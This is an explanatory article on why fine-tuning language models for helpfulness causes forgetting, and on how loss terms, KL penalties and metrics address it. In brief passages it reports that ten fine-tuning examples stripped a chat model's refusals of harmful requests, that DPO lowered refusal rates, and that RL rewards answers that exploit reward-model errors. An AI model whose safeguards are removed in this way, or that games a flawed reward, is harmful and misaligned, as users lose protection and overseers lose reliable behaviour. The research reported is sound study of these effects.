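# Training language models to be helpful without losing what they already know: loss functions, replay and other safeguards against forgetting

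## Why training a model to be helpful can damage its other abilities

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in stages. They first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it broad abilities such as recalling facts, coding and translating. They then train it on far less data to behave as they want, for instance to answer requests helpfully. This further training often weakens abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or simply forgetting. When the training was meant to make the model follow human wishes, they call the lost ability an alignment tax. Many of the remedies change the loss function, the number that training is meant to minimise.

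### What a model computes and how training changes it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9 and all the other tokens together 0.1. To produce an answer, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

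The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that the network uses to turn input into output. In the first stage, pretraining, the loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. At every step, the training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and makes that change.

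A base model, the product of pretraining, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there it continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

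Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on new data, and two kinds matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and trains the model to make them more probable, using the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it πθ, where θ stands for the weights. The reward can come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from human preferences. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two answers, trained a second network to predict their choices, and used that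 network's score as the reward. RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, but both can cause it, for the same reason.

### One set of weights for everything

Developers ordinarily compute the fine-tuning loss only on the new examples, so it doesn't measure changes in the model's other abilities, such as French or Python. This matters because the weights behind different abilities overlap heavily, so a change that improves one answer also alters others.

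A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose its output on an old question is w₁ + w₂, and the correct output is 1. Pretraining ended at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gives the right answer. On a new question, the output is w₁ alone, and the correct output is 0. Training on the new question lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged. This corrects the new answer but changes the old one from 1 to 0. Setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would have answered both questions correctly, but training didn't find this solution because the loss didn't include the old question. If lowering w₁ had also improved the old answer, training on the new question alone would have improved both, which is one way that fine-tuning can raise scores on tasks absent from its data.

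Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show the same thing in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using a small network that fits a curve. They trained it on points at the left of a graph, then on points at the right. When the loss included only the new points, the curve also moved on the left, and the old predictions became very inaccurate. They therefore define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data.

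Psychologists found this effect long before language models existed. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits its discovery to two papers, one by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and one by Ratcliff soon after. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget when they learn one list after another, but gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting "catastrophic interference" to distinguish it. It is also commonly called "catastrophic forgetting". In a further experiment, their network learned two lists without difficulty when it trained on both together, so the problem came from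 the order of training rather than the material.

French attributes forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to new inputs. The review describes training as movement through the space of all possible weight settings. Learning the first task takes the network to a point that suits that task. Learning the second moves it to another point, which may suit the first task very badly. In some parts of the space, even a small step can ruin performance on the first task.

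Current language models still lose abilities when the new data are narrow. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. Sixteen were popular public models for mathematics or code, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. The nutrition models' average estimation error fell from 35.3 to 16.4, but the share of non-food requests they recognised as such also fell, from 98.8% to 22.6%. One gave the greeting "Hello, world!" a carbohydrate value. When the meal description was in another language, the share of answers in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. Across all 19 models, scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Assistants are normally trained on much broader data than nutrition or competition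 mathematics, so these losses are probably closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

A lower score after fine-tuning does not always mean that a model has lost knowledge. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these. In one set-up, they deleted half of the rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted forms but still interpreted them correctly in the input, an ability that decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, roughly doubles the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruples the time until the internal representation does. A model pretrained on two languages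 and fine-tuned on one lost its abilities in the same order.

Early neural networks showed something similar. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, though later studies found cases of more severe forgetting. Users can't get the answer whether the knowledge is suppressed or lost, but the difference matters for repairing the model, because restoring a suppressed habit should take much less training than teaching the material again.

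### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" originally meant more than lost test scores. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one built without that constraint, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The EA Forum's entry on the term defines it as any additional cost of making AI aligned, and its references include a 2017 article by Yudkowsky on the extra development time involved.

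Work on language models narrowed the idea to something measurable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the formula

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the weights before alignment training and θ_safe the weights after it. If a model scores 70 before and 66 after, the tax is 4 points. A negative result is a bonus.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the term in early work on a helpful assistant at Anthropic. Their main intervention was a long prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions, but it made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (weights) better. It also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a language test, for models of every size. Prompting doesn't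 change a model's weights, so these losses were not forgetting. The researchers guessed that the prompt confused the smaller models.

A few months later, in 2022, Bai and colleagues did change the weights, by RL on human preferences, and again found that the effect depended on model size. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Small models scored much lower after the training, a drop that Bai and colleagues called a severe "alignment tax". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when the prompt included no worked examples, and about the same when it included some. They did not improve on trivia questions. Bai and colleagues noted that the training data may have suited the largest models best, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the same year, scored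 lower on some standard tests after its training.

This result is old, and it doesn't establish that large models always keep their other abilities. Marek and colleagues find that larger models forget less than smaller ones that start from the same pretraining loss, which they attribute to spare capacity. In the two-weight example, one setting of the weights gave the right answer to both questions, but a model with no spare capacity may have no such setting. When Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter, it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter had room for both. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a model today may have less spare capacity than one of the same size from 2022.

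Recent measurements also find costs that the 2022 tests did not look for:

- *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a run on HH-RLHF, the preference data that came out of Anthropic's early assistant work. Training on the full data raised the model's alignment score by 3.76 points and lowered its average on five general tests by 5.35.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks at calibration, the match between the probability a model puts on its answers and how often they are right. On 22,267 factual questions, base models made between 38 and 104 errors with high confidence. In the instruction-tuned versions such errors multiplied, and for one 12-billion-parameter model the standard measure of miscalibration rose from 0.017 to 0.264.
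- *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with records of human behaviour. Base models matched people better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every pairing, across model families and sizes, and the gap has widened over successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models.

A helpful assistant doesn't particularly need to imitate the noise in human choices, so losing that ability may be acceptable. Overconfidence about facts is harder to justify. Whether researchers find any damage depends partly on which abilities they test.

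### Measuring the distance from the original model

To limit unwanted change during training, a developer needs something to compare against. The usual choice is a reference model, written π0: a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same answers y, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

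The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so the direction has to be stated. Forward KL, KL(π0 ‖ πθ), averages over the reference model's answers, while reverse KL, KL(πθ ‖ π0), averages over the trained model's.

A base model might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a prompt's three possible answers. Fine-tuning might then change these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

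| Answer | π0 | πθ | Forward: π0 · ln(π0/πθ) | Reverse: πθ · ln(πθ/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.235 | 0.376 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.208 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.203 |

Forward KL is about 0.25 nats and reverse KL about 0.20, but they differ much more when an answer nearly vanishes. If fine-tuning had left B at 0.199 and C at 0.001, forward KL would be about 0.95 and reverse KL only 0.29. Forward KL weights C by the 0.2 that the base model gave it, so C's near-disappearance adds a lot to the total, while reverse KL weights C by 0.001, so it has almost no effect.

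Neither number measures whether the change was good. If A is the helpful answer, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.8 may be what the developer wanted. Both numbers also apply only to this prompt.

### Adding a term for what should stay

The repair for the two-weight model was to put the old question back into the loss. The general form of that repair is

L = L_target + λ · L_retain.

The target loss, L_target, trains the model to behave as wanted. The retention loss, L_retain, grows as earlier abilities get worse, and the retention weight λ sets how much it adds to the total loss. Marek and colleagues use this form. In their curve-fitting network, a KL penalty on the old points kept the curve in place on the left while it still fitted the new points on the right.

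When λ is zero, the formula is ordinary fine-tuning, and when λ is very large, the model hardly changes. Values in between trade target loss against retention loss. Suppose one version of the model reaches a target loss of 0.40 with a retention loss of 0.25, and a more cautious version reaches 0.55 with 0.05. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.425 and 0.555, so the first version is better. At λ = 1 they are 0.65 and 0.60, so the cautious version is better. The performance lost at a given λ also varies between models. Bai and colleagues used a sum of the same form to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in the networks that predict human preferences. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a network of 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one of 52 billion.

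The developer chooses every part of the formula. The target loss can be the SFT loss on example answers, an RL objective, or a loss on pairs of better and worse answers. The retention loss can be a KL divergence from the reference model, the ordinary next-token loss on older text, or a penalty on changing the weights. The inputs used to measure retention matter as much as the penalty, because preserving the model's behavior on chat prompts may do little to preserve its ability to write Python. The training answers can come from people, another model, or the model's own samples, and their source affects forgetting even without a retention loss. The developer can fix λ in advance or adjust it during training.

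## How forgetting is measured

Developers usually judge forgetting by comparing test scores from before and after fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reduce the comparison to two numbers, gain and drop:

gain = A(πθ, T) − A(π0, T)

drop = (1/M) · Σ [ A(π0, Tⱼ) − A(πθ, Tⱼ) ]

The gain is the rise in accuracy A on the target task T, and the drop is the average fall in accuracy across M other tasks, T₁ to T_M. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on the target task from 40% to 65%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 66% on one other task and rises from 50% to 52% on another. The gain is 25 points and the drop is (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point.

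A small drop in performance on old tasks means little unless the model also improves on the new one. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out that a developer can minimise forgetting by leaving the model unchanged.

### Comparing methods at equal learning

Gain and drop both depend on settings such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per training step), so one method can produce many combinations of the two. Researchers therefore train many versions of a model with each method and plot each version's score on the new task against its score on older tasks. A version is on the Pareto frontier if no other version does better on one score and at least as well on the other. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) draws one frontier for SFT and one for RL, based on dozens of trained models.

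Comparing a single run from each method can reverse their ranking. Suppose method A produces three versions, which gain 20, 28 and 30 points on the new task and lose 1, 3 and 12 points on old tasks, respectively. Method B's best version gains 27 and loses 6. A researcher who compares the version with the highest gain from each method will conclude that B forgets less, because it loses 6 points rather than 12. But A's second version gains more than B's best and loses half as much.

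Choosing a training run only by its score on the new task can exaggerate how much fine-tuning makes a model forget. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to call software tools. One supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than another, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. A researcher choosing by the new task alone would have picked the higher-scoring run and reported catastrophic forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also reran a case in which Chen and colleagues had found heavy forgetting from SFT. With different settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of older abilities.

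Two studies hold learning equal in simpler ways. Marek and colleagues trained every model to the same loss on the new data, then compared how much each had forgotten. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left a method out of its main comparison if the method's gain was below 80% of the median for standard RL methods.

Trying more settings can only improve a method's frontier, so a method with more runs has an advantage. The ranking can also depend on how much forgetting the developer will accept. On bar exam questions, Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers. When they allowed a drop of at most 2 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 8.6, a difference within the variation between runs. When they allowed a drop of up to 3 points, SFT still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5.

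### When the average stays flat and one ability collapses

The drop is an average over tasks, so gains on some can cancel a large loss on another. The rows in the invented example below run from the worst change to the best, and the last column gives the average change across that row and all the rows above it.

| Test | Before | After | Relative change | Average of the k worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
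| Coding | 60 | 36 | −40% | −40% (k = 1) |
| Translation | 80 | 80 | 0% | −20% (k = 2) |
| Logic | 40 | 44 | +10% | −10% (k = 3) |
| Science | 50 | 57 | +14% | −4% (k = 4) |
| Mathematics | 50 | 58 | +16% | 0% (k = 5) |

The average score falls only from 56 to 55, and the average relative change is zero, yet the model has lost two-fifths of its coding score. The last column is the worst-k curve, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in November 2026. For each test b they calculate the relative change Δ_b = (score after − score before) / score before, and then

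Δₖ = (1/k) · Σ Δ_b, summed over the k tests with the lowest Δ_b.

The curve starts at the worst single loss (k = 1) and ends, on the right, at the ordinary average. In experiments on models that handle both images and text, Kumar and colleagues found that 20 of 68 runs, counting both RL and comparison runs, had an average change above −5% but lost more than 20% on their worst test. One run had an average change of +0.4%, but its score for counting objects in pictures fell by 40.5%.

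The curve may compare two methods on different tests, since each method is judged on the test where it did worst. Kumar and colleagues reply that the rule is the same for every method and that any fixed test would miss some collapses. In their runs, seven of the ten tests were the worst for at least one method. Noise is a bigger problem at the left-hand end of the curve. The worst of ten noisy changes in score will usually be somewhat below zero even if training changed nothing. On the counting test, the original model scored 82.5 with a standard error of 3.4 points, so a fall of 3% or 4% there is weak evidence of forgetting, unlike a fall of 40%.

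The kind of test also matters. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop came from tests in which the model had to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on tests with fixed answer options were comparatively stable, so a suite made up only of those would have shown little forgetting. Most abilities also rose and fell together, and using three tests led to the same best settings as using all nine. However, the isolated collapses that Kumar and colleagues reported are a reason not to rely on so few tests in general.

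### Counting individual questions

Even the score on one test can hide forgetting, because it is an average. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 72 after, it may have kept all 70 and learned two more, or it may have lost 12 and gained 14. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that gaining one fact doesn't make up for losing another, since a correct answer about one US president doesn't help someone who asks about a different one. They count questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and questions that go from wrong to right as backward transfer. The change in the number of correct answers is backward transfer minus forgetting.

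On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses add false flips between right and wrong in both directions. If a model with accuracy a guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of its answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). With four options and 70 right answers out of 100, the 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. Harmon and colleagues multiply these 10 by the share of wrong answers after training, here 0.28, which gives 2.8 flips from luck in each direction. Subtracting these from the observed flips leaves 9.2 questions forgotten and 11.2 gained.

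This correction is probably too small. It treats questions the model guessed on before training as no more likely than others to be answered wrongly afterwards. If the model guesses on roughly the same 40 questions both times, about 7 answers will change from right to wrong by chance, and about 7 from wrong to right, which puts real forgetting nearer 5 questions than 9. Harmon and colleagues also let the models pick tokens partly at random, so even an untouched model would answer some questions differently on a second run. Testing the original model twice would show how many.

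The measure was applied to almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also produced substantial backward transfer in mathematics. One coding model appeared to have forgotten little when judged by its fall in accuracy, but a moderate amount when judged by the number of questions that flipped from right to wrong.

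Comparing only the start and the end of training also leaves out anything that the model learned on the way and then lost. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, test the model at several checkpoints, which are saved copies from different moments in training. For each prompt they estimate m, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and note the best value so far. The attained gain is the best value minus the starting value, averaged over prompts. The unrecovered loss is the best value minus the current value, averaged in the same way. It follows that

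net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

Two invented prompts illustrate the split.

| Prompt | Start | Middle | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The model has lost more than half of its best performance on prompt B, even though its net gain is 0.30. One of Shen and colleagues' coding runs had an attained gain of 41.8 points and an unrecovered loss of 12.4. With few samples per prompt, the measure overstates the loss, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

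### Rare successes and pass@k

A model may solve a hard problem only once in twenty attempts. Losing that ability barely changes its average accuracy, but it matters to a developer who can sample many answers and keep the one that works. It also matters for further RL, which can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples,

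pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k,

where m is again the probability that a single answer is correct, so pass@1 is just m.

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's chance of solving an easy problem in one attempt from 0.80 to 0.90, and lowers its chance on a hard problem from 0.05 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 42.5% to about 45%. But average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%, because pass@64 stays at almost 100% on the easy problem and drops from 96% to 6% on the hard one. When k is large, pass@k depends mostly on the problems the model rarely solves, and hardly changes when the model improves on problems it already solves often.

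Pass@k works best where a random guess is almost never right, as in programming. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model guessing at random will almost certainly pick the right letter at least once in 64 tries, so a high score would be weak evidence of knowledge.

### Loss on pretraining text

All these measures need tests, and no collection of tests covers everything a model can do. An alternative is to compare the model's next-token loss on text like that used in pretraining, before and after fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues did this for models they had pretrained themselves. They also converted the increase in loss into a more intuitive measure, the compute multiplier. A multiplier of 90% means the fine-tuned model predicts pretraining text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

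The loss changes smoothly and depends on every token, so it can reveal damage too slight to change any test answer. But it is an average, so it can hide a large change in a small part of the text. If Python makes up 1% of the text and the loss on Python rises from 1 nat to 2, the overall loss rises by only 0.01 nats. Computing the loss separately for categories such as code and each language would reveal this, if the developer thinks of the right categories.

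The measure also barely tests abilities that come from later training, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, because ordinary web text contains few examples of them. A model with a low loss on an encyclopedia article may still fail to give the same facts when a user asks. Finally, most developers do not publish their pretraining data. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model whose data are not public, they instead measured forgetting by accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

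### Erased, or only no longer triggered

To tell whether fine-tuning has erased an ability or only suppressed it, researchers try to restore the ability without teaching it again.

Changing the prompt is the lightest intervention. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed that fine-tuning skews how a model infers the task from a prompt but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a different prompt can elicit it again. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen models further trained on code. When asked general questions in the ordinary chat format, these models often added code to the reply or put the answer inside code, where the scoring software couldn't find it, and forgetting seemed large. Measured forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples.

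Brief retraining is a stronger test, but it has to rule out that the model is simply learning the answers again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

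Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model from different points in this training, trained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers to the held-out questions, because one invented person's birthday gives no information about another's. Accuracy on the held-out half was still nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and 96% for the copy from the end of training. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped giving them in reply to questions.

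The same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the refusals demonstrated the behaviour being tested, although ten examples are very few to teach that behaviour from scratch.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases in which recall of old facts collapsed and then partly returned while the model trained only on new facts. They explain this using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for possible next tokens. Suppose the correct answer to an old question is Boston, with a logit of 6, while another city from the old data has 4 and a city from the new data has 3. Early fine-tuning raises the logits of all the new answers,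 whatever the question. If it adds 5, the new city reaches 8 and becomes the top answer, but Boston still scores higher than the other old city.

To test this, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old question's logits into a part common to all questions of the same type and a part specific to the fact. When they subtracted the common part in a small model, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline that remained was caused by the fact-specific part and was real erosion of the stored facts.

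They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, on new facts. Recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it never recovered when they were the manufacturers of real products. In both cases, the team could restore most of the lost facts by removing from the total change in each weight matrix the single direction that accounted for most of it. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than an unedited one with the same accuracy on new ones.

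These results are about recall of separate facts, which retraining can test cleanly. Skills are harder to test this way, because practice on half of a set of programming problems can teach a model to solve the other half. A researcher could compare how fast the fine-tuned model improves with how fast a similar model that never had the skill improves, but such a model is hard to find.

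## Losses that teach helpfulness

A developer can teach helpfulness with example answers or with judgements about which of two answers is better. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others, and vice versa. The target loss acts directly only on the answers in the data, and the model's shared weights determine how the rest of the probability is divided among other answers.

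### Cross-entropy on demonstrations

SFT applies the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, to the tokens of an example answer:

L_SFT = −Σ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's t-th token. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10 nats. Three quarters of it comes from the last token.

Demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid, and training on good answers can make similar bad ones more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open assistant model, on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The probability of incorrect solutions also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

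### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

Comparisons supply the missing information. For each prompt x, a person's choice between two answers gives a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Researchers call a network trained to predict such choices, like the one Bai and colleagues used, a reward model, and write its score as r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y⁺:

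P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

In the second stage, the developer freezes the reward model and trains the language model by RL to maximise

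E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ π0),

where the average E runs over answers sampled from πθ, and the KL term penalises distance from the reference model. Each sampled answer changes the weights in the direction that raises its log-probability, in proportion to its reward. Software usually subtracts an average score first, so that below-average answers become less likely.

In RL, the model rarely samples answers to which it assigns very low probability, so training seldom changes it as abruptly as a surprising demonstration can. RL's main weakness is that the reward reflects only the qualities that people compared, so training can damage translation or coding without lowering the reward. Training also makes answers more likely when they earn a high reward because of an error in the reward model.

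### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It relies on a known solution to the RL objective above. As Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, the best possible policy is

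π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model being trained in place of π*, gives

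L_DPO = −ln σ( β · [ ln( πθ(y⁺ | x) / π0(y⁺ | x) ) − ln( πθ(y⁻ | x) / π0(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

The first logarithm is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, and the second is the change in the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

### How DPO can make the good answer less likely

Suppose the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −10, and β is 0.1.

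| Situation | Chosen | Rejected | Difference between the changes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Only the chosen answer moves | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.37 |

In the case where both answers become less likely, the good answer's probability falls to about a seventh of what it was, yet the loss improves exactly as much as in the case where only the good answer becomes more likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

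*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives when this happens. Let g⁺ be the direction in which a change to the weights raises ln πθ(y⁺ | x) fastest, and g⁻ the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. To a first approximation, the chosen answer's probability then changes in proportion to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻.

If g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), then g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻ = 1 − 2 = −1, so the chosen answer becomes less likely. The two answers rely on some of the same weights, so changing those weights to make the rejected answer less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

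The logarithm makes the imbalance worse. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability contains the factor 1/πθ(y⁻ | x), which grows as that probability shrinks. Pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero can make the loss arbitrarily small, whatever the chosen answer's probability, as long as it is not zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of chosen answers also fell on held-out test data.

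Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement, and their 2024 paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, examines which tokens gain the lost probability. They trained models on single prompts with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as "yes".

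DPO lowers the probability of chosen answers most when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Razin and colleagues measured similarity by summing the model's internal representations over the tokens of each answer, which gives vectors h⁺ for the chosen answer and h⁻ for the rejected one, and scoring the pair as h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖². They then ran DPO on 512-pair groups with different scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group.

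The same team used DPO to train two assistants to refuse dangerous requests, with no competing goal of being helpful. The training lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar. Both models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs the chosen and the rejected answer were both refusals. Making the rejected refusal less likely also made the chosen one less likely, and compliant answers became more likely.

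Displacement is often harmless in other cases. DPO has improved general instruction following in many projects, and Razin and colleagues infer that in such cases the probability lost by preferred answers probably goes to other acceptable answers.

### Adding a likelihood term

The usual repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues divide it by the answer's length |y⁺| in tokens:

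L = L_DPO − α · ln πθ(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺|.

If the answers in the table are ten tokens long and α is 1, the total loss is 1.57 when both answers fall in probability and 0.57 when only the chosen answer rises, so the loss now distinguishes the two cases.

Pang and colleagues tested the likelihood term on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. One round of training raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% with the term, but only to 61.8% without it. The log-probability of the correct solutions rose during training with the term and fell without it. Running SFT on the correct solutions first and plain DPO afterwards reached only 60.3%, so the term has to be applied during DPO. Three further rounds, with new solutions each time, brought accuracy to 81.6%.

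The benefit was much smaller in a test on general chat. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset rated by an AI model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, the term raised the length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the raw rate at 21.9%. Losing probability on one particular answer probably matters less in chat, where a prompt has many good answers, than in mathematics, where a problem has one right result. The best weight was 0.03. The team tried nothing above 0.5, where the two losses started out about equal, because they thought preference learning should remain the main signal.

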